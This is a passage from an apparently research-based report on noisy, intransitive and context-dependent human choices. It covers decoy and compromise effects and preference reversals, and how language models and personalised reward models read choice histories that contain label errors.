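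Regenwetter and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a person whose ranking changes can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever being intransitive. They retested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality and found one significant violation among the eight people and one borderline violation (p = 0.05). They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting those likely to show cycles. Each student again chose 20 times between each pair. The experiment used three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with non-cash prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student violated the triangle inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the non-cash set.

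In the same experiment, the number of cycles was a poor guide to who violated the triangle inequalities. Each student's choices within a set of gambles contained 200 triples. The student with the significant violations had 29 cycles in one set and 46 in another, but several students whose choices satisfied every triangle inequality had more than 29. The highest count was 55, about what coin tosses would produce, so these students may have had no strong preference.

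The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak but rejected the new test. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he imagines someone who makes the same three choices 100 times, producing one cycle in 66 rounds and the opposite cycle in the other 34. Every round is intransitive, but the three probabilities are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, so the triangle sum is 0.98, which passes the test. He concluded that researchers must look at which choices occur together.

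He also questioned whether the students' choices were independent, as the test assumes. For 15 of the 18 students, choices in two rounds agreed less the further apart the rounds were, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) later described a model in which true preferences drift and random errors also affect each choice. A year-long choice history would presumably contain both drift and error.

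Birnbaum's alternative is the *true-and-error model*. It assumes that a person has one true pattern of preferences within a block of trials, transitive or not, and makes an independent error on each pair with its own probability e₁, e₂ or e₃. The probability of observing the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is then

P(cycle observed) = p(ABC) × (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + p(cycle) × (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + …

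Here p(ABC) is the probability that the person's true ranking is A, B, C; p(cycle) is the probability that their true pattern is the cycle; and the dots stand for the six other patterns. Presenting each pair twice in a block lets researchers estimate the error rates from how often the two choices agree. If cycles are more frequent than those errors explain, that is evidence that some of them are true.

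Repeating all three comparisons is especially informative. If each choice has a 20% chance of error, someone with a fixed ranking produces the same cycle both times in less than 2% of cases, compared with 26% for someone with a true cycle.

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) applied this approach to 327 people choosing among Tversky's gambles, with prizes 100 times as large as in the original. They estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive on the triple they analysed. Among the 183 most consistent participants, 141 shared one transitive ranking and 17 had the reverse ranking.

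Yet Birnbaum found cycles when he applied the same model to data from Butler and Pogrebna, who had tested whether people choose the gamble more likely to give the better outcome. That rule produces cycles for some gambles. For example, X pays 15, 15 or 3 with equal chances, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5 with equal chances. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. The 100 participants made choices in 11 such triples, twice each. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three triples, but they ran in the opposite direction from the one the rule predicts. He estimated that, averaged over all 11 triples, 18% of participants truly had that cycle.

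For the X, Y and Z above, the estimate was 51%. That figure is unreliable because the model fitted this triple badly. But 26 of the 100 people showed the same cycle both times, even though they had to rank the gambles in between, which is hard to explain as error. Nobody showed the predicted cycle twice.

Ranyard and colleagues have made the strongest case for Tversky. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) they keep weak stochastic transitivity as their main criterion because it is transparent, and because a person who fails even this condition casts doubt on theories that give each option its own value. They also replace Tversky's sharp threshold with a gradual one. In their model the probability of taking the larger prize is

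P(larger prize) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁d)))

where d is the number of steps between the gambles, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for the extremes. This is the logistic model again, except that its input is a comparison between two options and not a value for each. For the student who took the better chance in 85% of the extreme pairs, Ranyard and colleagues estimated a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. The probability of taking the larger prize then falls from 82% at one step to 64%, 40% and 20%. Somewhere between two and three steps the preference turns over.

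They fitted such models to Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 participants in total. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for almost 30% of them and had strong support in a Bayesian comparison for 35%. For violations of the triangle inequality, the figures were 15.5% and 23.3%. The group also tested whether a trial session or another set of choices by the same person could predict these patterns, which would not be possible if they were random error. Of the 29 people they expected to be intransitive, 19 were best described by an intransitive model, compared with 4 of the 31 others.

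| Choices analysed | People | Classed as intransitive | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 8, selected from 18 | 5 | Weak stochastic transitivity, original test |
| The same eight, retested by Ranyard and colleagues | 8 | 3 | Weak stochastic transitivity, corrected test |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, new experiment | 18 | 1 | Triangle inequality |
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez | 327 | about 1% | True-and-error model, one triple |
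| Butler and Pogrebna's data, reanalysed by Birnbaum | 100 | 18% on average, for one of the two cycles | True-and-error model, 11 triples |
| Five studies, reanalysed by Ranyard and colleagues | 116 | about 30% to 35% | Best model violates weak stochastic transitivity |
| The same five studies | 116 | about 16% to 23% | Best model violates the triangle inequality |

Much of the gap between 1% and 35% arises because the two groups count different things. Ranyard and colleagues class someone as intransitive if the best model violates the condition in any of ten triples, while the 1% concerns a single triple. Their 35% may also include people whose rankings merely changed. The triangle inequality should exclude most of those people, so 16% to 23% is a better guide to true cycles in these studies, though uneven errors could still inflate it. Two of the five studies tested only people whose earlier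 choices had suggested intransitivity. The 116 includes the 26 people those studies screened out, and nobody knows how they would have chosen. In Regenwetter and colleagues' unselected group, the Bayesian comparison supported a violation of the triangle inequality for only one of 18 students.

The two sides disagree less about Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder, and Ranyard and colleagues found the sharp threshold clearly better than the gradual model for only a handful of people. True cycles probably exist in a minority of people, mostly when the options trade one attribute against another in small steps. All of these experiments used gambles designed to elicit cycles. A cycle in an ordinary choice history is more likely to come from error or a changed preference, but we can't tell from these experiments how often people's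 choices between a language model's answers are truly circular.

### What a summary keeps in each case

To calculate how much accuracy the wrong summary loses, suppose the summary writer describes the person with a single ranking, A, B, C, and the reader model uses it to predict held-out choices spread evenly over the three pairs. The person makes random errors in 11% of choices, so no reader can expect to predict more than 89% correctly.

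| Why the history contains a cycle | Accuracy with the ranking | Accuracy with a better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Error around one ranking | 89% | 89%: the ranking is already the best summary |
| Three equally common moods | 54% | 89% if it gives each mood's ranking and the reader knows the mood |
| A circular rule | 63% | 89% if it states the rule |

For error, the ranking correctly leaves the cycle out. Adding "but sometimes prefers C to A" would present a slip as a preference.

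When a person's preferences change with mood, a single ranking predicts barely better than guessing because it leaves out the fact that the person has three rankings, one for each mood. A reader that doesn't know the current mood can reach 63% accuracy by following the pairwise majorities, which a summary could list as "usually A over B, B over C and C over A". This list predicts better than any single ranking, but it makes the person's preferences look circular when they are consistent within each mood. It is far better to identify what changes the ranking. "Chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught" covers all three of the advisor's rankings and would also work for a fourth building. The summary writer can discover this only if the history records where she taught. If the moods are actually different people sharing an account, each person needs a separate summary.

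For the headphone shopper, any single ranking must get at least one of the three pairs backwards, and the reader model will then be wrong about that pair 89% of the time. The rule "Takes the cheaper product unless the prices are within £10, then takes the better-rated one" keeps the whole pattern. It also predicts choices missing from the history. For example, it predicts that the shopper would take a fourth product, priced at £36 and rated 6, over B but not over C. When all the products appear together, a rule for pairs no longer settles the choice, and the effect of the other options on display becomes important.

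Asking the person to check the summary may not expose a false ranking. One of Tversky's students explained, quite accurately, that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive. People like this would probably approve a transitive ranking of their preferences, even though it gets one pair backwards.

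## Choices that reverse with the options, the wording or the situation

When the headphone shopper sees three products side by side, the third can change how the shopper ranks the other two. The form of the question and the occasion can also change a choice. Unlike choice errors, these reversals recur whenever the context does, but reversals and errors look alike in a choice history that leaves out the context.

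### An option that almost nobody takes

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among products in six categories, each described by two numbers. One of the sets of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

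The target *dominates* the decoy because it is better and costs the same. The competitor costs more than the decoy, so it does not dominate it. Students chose decoys only about 2% of the time, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Psychologists call this increase the *attraction effect*.

Those comparisons were between different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Excluding the few cases where they had first picked a decoy, they changed 109 of 541 choices. In 69 of these changes they switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 they switched the other way. Random error alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the decoys account for about 29 of the changes, or 5% of the choices. Most of the remaining changes look like the ordinary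 error found in repeat experiments. Huber and colleagues suspected that the effect was smaller here because students repeated their earlier answers.

### Why fixed values cannot produce the effect

The attraction effect violates *regularity*, the principle that adding an option cannot raise the chance of choosing an existing one. If every option in set S is also in a larger set T, regularity requires that, for any option x in S,

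P(x chosen from S) ≥ P(x chosen from T)

The logistic model always satisfies this condition. With three options its formula is

P(x) = exp(u_x) / (exp(u_x) + exp(u_y) + exp(u_d))

Adding the decoy d increases the denominator but not the numerator, so x's share must fall, however little the person values d.

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) gave 372 students a similar choice between a $1.90 beer of quality 65 and a $2.80 beer of quality 75. Some students also saw a third beer that one of these two dominated. The last column gives the difference in value at which the logistic model reproduces each row.

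| Options | Chose the $1.90 beer | Chose the $2.80 beer | Value of $1.90 beer minus value of $2.80 beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two beers alone | 31% | 69% | −0.80 |
| With a $2.20 beer of quality 65 | 43% | 55% | −0.25 |
| With a $3.10 beer of quality 75 | 19% | 77% | −1.40 |

In the logistic model, this difference should be the same in every row. If it stays at −0.80 and the $2.20 beer takes 2% of the choices, the share of the $1.90 beer should fall from 31% to about 30%, but it rose to 43%.

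Changing tastes would not explain the increase either. Any ranking that puts the $1.90 beer first among three also puts it first among two, so adding a third beer cannot make it more popular, even if rankings differ between people or change with their moods. Carelessness would not explain the increase, because students who picked at random among three beers would choose this one only 33% of the time. Some of the increase could be chance, since different students saw the different sets, but Simonson's analysis of the beers together with a similar set of cars found an effect far too large to be explained by chance.

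Dominated options cause a problem for the logistic model even when people see only two options at a time. Suppose someone picks the target over the competitor half the time and the decoy over the competitor 30% of the time. The model then assigns the target and competitor equal values and the decoy a value 0.85 lower, so it predicts that this person will pick the decoy over the target 30% of the time. But the decoy has the same price as the target and lower quality, so nobody who noticed this would pick it. Huber and colleagues make the general point that the decoy would have to be infinitely far below the target on the scale but only a finite distance below the competitor.

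### The pull of the middle

Simonson also tested whether people favour an option because it lies between two others. Students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition (rated 90) and one 6 miles away in fair condition (rated 75). Half chose the one 6 miles away. When the description also mentioned an apartment 1 mile away in poorer condition (rated 60), which was not available to rent, 66% chose the one 6 miles away. If the students' values were fixed, this share would not have changed, since nobody could choose the third apartment.

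In the *compromise effect*, people choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the set. Across five product categories, middle options gained an average of 17.5 points, and the gain was significant in nine of 11 cases. Choosing the middle can be a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the market. However, Simonson had told the students the range of each attribute across all brands, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators, so they had less need to infer it from the options offered.

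His explanation is that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason they could defend, such as that an option is better than the decoy or is a compromise. To test this, he told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. The attraction effect was 17 points larger in this group on average, but the compromise effect was hardly any larger, so the evidence supports his explanation better for decoys than for compromises.

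### Where the attraction effect disappears

Most experiments on the attraction effect described products with numbers, as Huber and colleagues did. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the effect also occurs when people can see or try the options. The effect was significant in four of five comparisons that gave only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. It was never significant in the other 27, where people usually saw, tasted or touched at least one attribute.

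In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. A third option, the decoy, was a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both chance and prize. When the chances appeared as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the share taking the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When the same chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

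Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the best-known examples. In the original experiment, 59 business students chose between magazine subscriptions. The share choosing print and web access together rose from 43% to 72% when a print-only subscription at the same price was added. The effect did not appear among 515 picnickers or in a later sample of 2,003 web users.

Some of the null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples were small. The first 19 studies had between 68 and 681 participants each, but a study would need roughly 950 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 59%, about the average in the 1982 experiment. The direction of the results is more informative, because the decoy lowered the target's share in those 19 studies as often as it raised it. That would be unlikely if the decoy consistently raised the share by nine points.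 For instance, 39% of people chose a normal grape drink after tasting it alongside normal cherry and watered-down grape, compared with 53% when the watered-down drink was absent (p = 0.06).

However, *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites context effects in field data as well as in the laboratory. One of the field studies it cites, by Doyle and colleagues, used products such as orange juice and batteries. Frederick and colleagues list that study's attributes, price and quality, as numeric, so it doesn't contradict their account.

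People choosing between a language model's answers mostly read text. In the closest comparable study, 199 people read short descriptions of the food and atmosphere at Italian restaurants, and the target's share of choices was 47% without the decoy and 49% with it. The attraction effect is therefore probably small when people choose between essays or explanations. It could be larger when an assistant presents phones or flights in a table of prices and ratings.

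### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

A preference can reverse when the question changes, even if the options stay the same. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between paired bets and later to bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, the other a larger prize. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance often bid more for the one with the larger prize. For example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of £10 to a 20% chance of £50, but value the first at £9 and the second at £11.

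Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a bid by starting with the prize and adjusting downwards for the chance of losing. A choice has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence on it. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same kind of reversal among casino customers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

A choice history can mix the same two kinds of question if an app's users sometimes pick the better of two answers and sometimes give a star rating. Someone might rate detailed answers higher but still pick a short answer over a detailed one when shown both.

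### How much of this noise can imitate

People's choices can also differ from the prices they name when their preferences are stable. Suppose a bet is worth £16 to someone, and they can have £14 for certain instead. Their judgement of the bet's value is normally distributed around £16, with a standard deviation of £4 when they choose and £2 when they name a price.

A person who values a bet at £16 can still misjudge it when choosing or pricing. Offered a certain £14 instead, they take the money whenever their judgement of the bet falls below £14, which happens 31% of the time. When asked to price the bet, they put it below £14 only 16% of the time. They therefore seem more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although the bet's value to them hasn't changed. If the errors in choosing and pricing are independent, they will take the £14 but price the bet above it in 26% of cases, and choose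 the bet but price it below £14 in 11%. Researchers have usually taken this kind of imbalance as evidence of a preference reversal.

O'Donoghue and colleagues examined how often noise could explain differences between choices and valuations (answers such as prices) in 323 experiments. In 72% of the experiments, participants were more likely to favour the safer option when choosing than when giving valuations. The usual statistical test, which assumes that stable preferences produce the same percentages in choices and valuations, rejected stable preferences in 67% of the experiments. But noise can make the percentages differ even when preferences are stable, so the researchers worked out which combinations of percentages stable preferences allow under different assumptions.

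| Assumptions in addition to stable preferences | Experiments outside the allowed range | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are spread symmetrically around their average | 45% | 20% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% |
| Noise is symmetric | 11% | 3% |

The last row allows a large gap between choices and valuations because groups can mix people with different kinds of noise. For example, half of a group might prefer the safe bet and always choose it, but price it higher only half the time. The other half might prefer the risky bet and always price it higher, but choose it only half the time. Together, 75% of the choices would favour the safe bet but only 25% of the valuations would, although nobody's preference has changed. The gap cannot exceed 50 percentage points under any of these assumptions.

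The evidence against stable preferences is much stronger when the choices and valuations come from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed 84 sets of such data and rejected stable average preferences in 77% to 82% of them, depending on the method. But people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when valuing in the rest. The tests assume that preferences and noise are normally distributed, but the valuations were skewed, so some rejections may be due to that assumption. Real reversals between choosing and valuing probably exist, but the common claim that choosing makes people more cautious looks much less secure.

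A summary writer who has both a person's ratings and their choices can check whether the two favour the same kind of answer. If the ratings favour detailed answers 80% of the time but the choices favour short ones 70% of the time, and there are enough of each to rule out chance, symmetric noise around one preference can't explain the difference. The summary should then report the ratings and the choices separately.

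### Reversals to remove and preferences to state

People would want a system to ignore some of the things that change their choices. If someone learned that they had picked an answer because it came first, they would probably not want the system to favor answers that come first. They would say the same of most decoys. But if they had chosen a short answer because they were at work, they would want the system to record that reason.

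Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, give the example of Alice, who wants technical terms when she asks a medical question while studying for an exam, but plain language when she asks the same question during her own medical emergency. They therefore define preferences separately for each person and problem, recording both what the person prefers and how much it matters.

People may violate regularity, becoming more likely to choose an option when another is added, and still stand by their choice. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive main course. If the dishes cost £14, £18 and £24, this diner won't order the £24 one, but might do so once a £32 dish joins the menu. The diner would happily defend this rule. In another of their examples, a woman in a small town likes a hat less if the shop has a second one, because a neighbour could buy it. Conversely,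 someone who habitually clicks on the first answer can look perfectly consistent but would still want the system to disregard the habit.

| What changes the choice | Would the person want to keep it? | What the summary should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Display order | Almost certainly not | The preference after averaging over both orders |
| A decoy | Usually not | The preference without the decoy, if there is one |
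| Being the middle option | Perhaps, if it is a deliberate rule | The rule, once the person has confirmed it |
| Choosing or rating | Unclear | Both results, if noise can't explain the difference |
| Task, audience or occasion | Usually | Each preference with the situation it belongs to |

A summary should leave out reversals that the person disowns, because a model that reads the summary will act on whatever it contains. The note "prefers the more expensive product when a worse one is next to it" would mainly help a shopping assistant sell this person the more expensive product. By contrast, "wants plain language when ill" describes a preference that an assistant can use to help them.

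Removing the influence of the other options does not always reveal a settled preference. In the apartment experiment, 50% of students chose the closer apartment in one set and 66% in the other, and there is no obvious reason to treat either figure as the true one. Even a choice between two options is made in a context. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that many researchers conclude from preference reversals that people construct their preferences while answering. In such cases the most accurate summary may be "has no settled preference between a shorter journey and a better apartment".

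The summary that best predicts a person's choices may also differ from the one that serves them best. Frederick and colleagues asked people to choose between a $350 television with a picture rating of 5.5 and a $503 one rated 8.0. Only 33% chose the $350 television, but 57% did when a decoy, a $339 television rated 3.5, was also on offer. If one person behaved like this group, a reader model that ignored the decoy would always predict the $503 television. It would be right 67% of the time without the decoy but at most 43% of the time with it, when predicting the $350 television would be right 57% of the time. A summary that includes the decoy's influence would therefore score better in a test on held-out choices, even if the person would rather not be influenced by it.

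The choices also don't show which reversals a person endorses. Suppose two people choose short answers on weekdays and long ones on Sundays. One enjoys reading at the weekend. The other switches to a phone on Sundays and taps whichever answer is at the top, which in the phone app happens to be the longer one. If the history records only the day and the chosen and rejected answers, it will be identical for both people. A longer history won't distinguish them, because both patterns repeat every Sunday.

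Asking people to explain their choices could strengthen the decoy effect that the question is supposed to detect, because Simonson's students were more influenced by decoys when they expected to justify their choices. Someone who explains that the $350 television is "clearly better than the $339 one" is right, but hasn't given a reason to prefer it to the $503 one. It may work better to ask whether the assistant should still pick the $350 television next time if the $339 one is out of stock.

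### What a record of two options leaves out

A history that contains only the chosen option and one rejected option omits the other options that were shown. Suppose an app shows answers of 50, 150 and 400 words on Tuesday, and a person picks the 150-word answer. On Thursday it shows answers of 150, 400 and 1,000 words, and they pick the 400-word one. The person chose the middle length both times, but the history may record "150 words over 400" and then "400 words over 150", which looks like an error or a changed mind.

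Decoys disappear from the record in the same way. Suppose one person chooses as Simonson's students did, and the history records only the choices between the $1.90 and $2.80 beers. In these choices, the person picks the $1.90 beer 44% of the time when the $2.20 decoy is present and 20% of the time when the $3.10 decoy is. If the shop shows both decoys equally often, the overall share is 32%, almost the same as the 31% without a decoy. Averaging removes the attraction effect, much as shuffling removes the effect of display order. If the shop shows only the $2.20 decoy, the history gives 44%, and the summary writer will conclude that this person is close to indifferent.

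A reader model can't correct this even with the full history, because neither the history nor the summary includes the decoy. A sufficiently capable model might guess that something was missing, but it couldn't tell which beer had been on the shelf.

When an app shows only two answers at a time, there is no third option on the screen to act as a decoy or make one of them a compromise. But the apartment in Simonson's study influenced students even though they couldn't choose it. An answer that someone has just dismissed by asking for another might influence the next choice in the same way, and a record of the two later answers would not include it. To make such effects detectable, the app would have to save every option the person saw, the order on the screen and the wording of the question.

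## What a model does with a noisy choice history in its prompt

Even a complete record of what a person saw and chose helps only if the model reading it uses it well. Errors in the record do a good deal of harm if the model treats them as preferences, because one misplaced click can then change its next prediction. At the other extreme, the model may use the questions and answers in the history but make little use of which answer the person chose each time. Errors then do very little harm, but the model is not much use for predicting what the person wants.

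### How an ideal reader would weigh an error

Suppose a person prefers either short answers or long ones, departs from that preference with probability e, and has chosen short answers S times and long ones L times. For a reader that starts with no opinion, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the person prefers short answers = ((1 − e) / e)^(S − L)

With an error rate of 0.20, each short choice multiplies the odds by four and each long choice divides them by four. After three short choices and one long one, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The long choice cancels one of the short ones but doesn't change the conclusion.

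How sure the reader should be depends on the error rate it assumes for people's choices. At a rate of 0.30, the same four choices give a probability of 84%. At 0.01, they give 99.99%, and the first choice alone gives 99%. If that choice was a misplaced click, the reader would be 99% sure of the wrong preference at that point.

A longer history can make up for a higher error rate, as the calculations on majorities showed. Poddar and colleagues (2024) tested Variational Preference Learning, a method that converts a history into a numerical representation of the user, by flipping labels that record which option the person chose. The method tolerated more flipped labels when histories were longer. But a longer history can only help a reader that combines the choices in it.

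### Wrong labels that lower accuracy

Most research on wrong labels in prompts concerns tasks with a correct answer. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave language models ten labelled examples and asked them to label a new one. The examples came from a collection in which the researchers had flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. In one task, the models decided whether a tweet was hateful, and the examples were the tweets most similar to it.

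| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, accuracy | 71.4% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 64.7% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, accuracy | 74.6% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

When half of the labels in a two-label task are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about the right answers. With 30% flipped, most labels are still right, but the models had already lost 7 to 9 points. The prompt asked plainly whether each tweet was hateful, so a reader could have used their own judgement to discount some of the mislabelled examples. The models probably copied labels from tweets that resembled the new one.

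Label noise affected Llama2-7B far less when the examples were selected by a different method, because those examples helped it little even with correct labels. Its accuracy was 59.5% with clean labels and 60.0% with 30% of them flipped. The method mostly selected tweets without hate speech, which Kang and colleagues say made the models both less accurate and less sensitive to noise.

The researchers corrected the labels with a small model that read all ten examples together. This kept accuracy roughly level as the noise increased. They trained the small model on a tenth of the data, with labels they knew to be clean, but nobody has such a set for a choice history. A model can often tell that a hateful tweet has been mislabelled, but it can't tell from two good answers alone which one this person likes. A corrector that changed every choice that didn't fit the rest would also wrongly change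 the leisure choices of user B, who wants short answers at work and long ones at home.

These models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the losses says little about today's assistants.

### Labels that hardly matter

Wang and colleagues found the opposite failure in their label-reversal test. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in histories given to personalised reward models, which score answers for a particular user. Each history contained four pairs of answers, and the users were simulated. In one dataset, one type of user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one.

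The researchers sometimes swapped the labels in only some of the four pairs. They kept a swapped history only if every simulated user who fitted it would prefer the other answer to the new question, so a model that used the labels correctly should always have changed its prediction. On average, only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap changed.

In the dataset with two types of user, adding the four-pair histories raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06% for the model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 49.55% to 99.81% for the one built on Llama3.2-1B. On new questions, where guessing would give 50%, the same histories raised accuracy only from 49.88% to 53.33% for Qwen and from 49.92% to 51.88% for Llama.

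Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. They drew the four pairs for each of the 7,516 training examples from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. Almost every example therefore had its own set of four pairs, so a model could have memorised the right answer for each set without learning what the labels meant. That would explain why the gain nearly disappeared on new questions.

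Telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. When both training and testing included this instruction, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.83% to 8.98% in the dataset with two types of user. In a dataset with four types, that share fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and accuracy on new questions fell from 60.46% to 58.80%.

The researchers ran this test only on reward models built from these two language models, which have about half a billion and one billion parameters and were trained to score answers. A large assistant reading the same history might use the labels much better, but only a label-reversal test on that assistant could show whether it does.

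### Why a reader that misses the labels looks robust

Suppose the labels decide a share s of a reader's predictions, and the rest depend on something else, such as the model's general idea of a good answer. Then

accuracy = s × m + (1 − s) × b

Here m is the probability that the labels point to the right answer, and b is the reader's accuracy when it doesn't use them. Choice errors lower m but not b, so they reduce accuracy by s times the fall in m. Having a history raises accuracy by s × (m − b), which also shrinks in proportion to s.

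The majority of nine choices on one question of taste always gives the right preference if there are no errors, and gives it 90% of the time if the error rate is 0.30. The accuracy of a reader that always follows the majority therefore drops from 100% to 90%. A reader that follows the majority for a tenth of its predictions and guesses the rest drops from 55% to 54%. In a test that reported only the loss from noise, the second reader would look ten times as robust.

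Two tests together can distinguish these readers. One reverses all the labels, and the other flips just a few.

| Reader | All labels reversed | One label in ten flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs all the choices | Predicts the opposite | Rarely changes its prediction |
| Copies the most similar past choice | Predicts the opposite | Changes whenever the flipped label is on that choice |
| Misses the labels | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

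A method that makes a reader use the labels also makes its predictions more vulnerable to errors in those labels. Wang and colleagues developed a method that uses each pair in the history to adjust a small set of the model's weights, so that answers like the chosen one score higher and answers like the rejected one score lower. With this method, 77.81% of the initially correct predictions changed after a reversal, and accuracy on new questions rose to 75.40% for Qwen in the dataset with two types of user. Variational Preference Learning, which they also tested with four pairs, stayed at about 50% accuracy on that dataset.

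Their method adds the adjustments from the four pairs, and reversing a label reverses that pair's adjustment. If the correct labels would all give adjustments of the same size and direction, one wrong label cancels a right one and halves the total, and two wrong labels reduce it to zero. With 40 such pairs, a single error would remove only a twentieth of the total. The researchers did not test the method on histories with errors, but an ideal reader also treats a wrong label as cancelling a right one.

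### Random choices in the flight task

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) adds errors to the simulated user's choices in a task devised by Qiu and colleagues. A model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which one the user chose. After four rounds, it makes a fifth recommendation. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and takes the flight with the highest weighted total, unless the researchers replace that choice with a random one.

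An ideal assistant can solve this task with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for every combination of weights and updates it after each round:

new probability of a combination ∝ old probability × probability of the observed choice under that combination

When a user keeps choosing cheap flights with two stops, combinations of preferences that include a strong dislike of high prices become more probable, and those that include a strong dislike of stops become less probable. The table gives the share of fifth-round recommendations that matched the user's true preference.

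| Choices in the test | Ideal assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No random choices | 81.1% |
| One random choice | 68.3% |
| Three random choices | 42.0% |
| Guessing among three flights | 33.3% |

Even without errors, the assistant was wrong 19% of the time because four choices often leave several combinations of weights possible. One random choice raised its error rate by another 13 points. A random pick among three flights is the user's favourite a third of the time, so a choice that was actually wrong must have raised the error rate by more than that. With so few choices, errors seriously reduce even an ideal reader's accuracy, and a preference summary written from the same four choices could not restore it.

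The language model Gemma-2 9B, as its developers released it, agreed with the ideal assistant at about the rate expected by chance, whether or not the history contained random choices. As with the reward models above, noise barely lowered its agreement because that agreement was already near chance without noise.

Training on this task changed that. A version trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and a version trained on the user's true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. For both, agreement fell significantly only when there were three random choices. The true choices are harder to learn from because they often depend on weights that cannot yet be inferred from the history, so the model is trained on answers it could not have worked out. The assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they are based on the evidence in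 the history.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also used the trained models' internal activity to estimate what the models had inferred about the user. When the history contained random choices, these inferences were more certain than the ideal assistant's. The researchers suspect that their measuring method may have caused this, because they had calibrated it on clean data.

### Long histories that a model leaves unused

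When the choices contain no errors, we can see how much a model learns from the choices themselves. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who each divide a budget of 100 between two investments, whose prices vary from round to round. One investment pays out if event A happens and the other if event B happens, and the events are equally likely. A cautious customer buys similar amounts of both, while a bold one puts nearly everything into the cheaper investment.

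The simulated customers maximise

U = w × u(larger payout) + (1 − w) × u(smaller payout), with w = 1 / (2 + δ)

The function u flattens as payouts grow, and it flattens faster for more *risk-averse* customers. The number δ measures *disappointment aversion*. Both payouts count equally when δ is 0, and the smaller one gets about 66% of the weight when δ is 0.9. The researchers gave language models histories of 1, 5, 25 or 125 choices and asked them to recommend allocations for 25 new budgets.

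For a fairly typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the best allocation on average after only five choices, and they were no better after 125. Longer histories didn't improve its recommendations for most other kinds of customer either, including many for whom there was still room to improve. GPT-5 learned more about risk aversion from longer histories, mainly for the more risk-averse customers. But for the fairly typical customer, whose δ was 0.1, its recommendations still implied a δ of about 0 after 125 choices.

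Three standard statistical methods, including one that averages the most similar past choices, kept improving for nearly all customers as the history grew from 5 to 125 choices, so the longer histories contained useful information that GPT-5 did not use. Claude improved for most kinds of customer and learned both traits, so this isn't a limit of language models in general. Gemini improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion.

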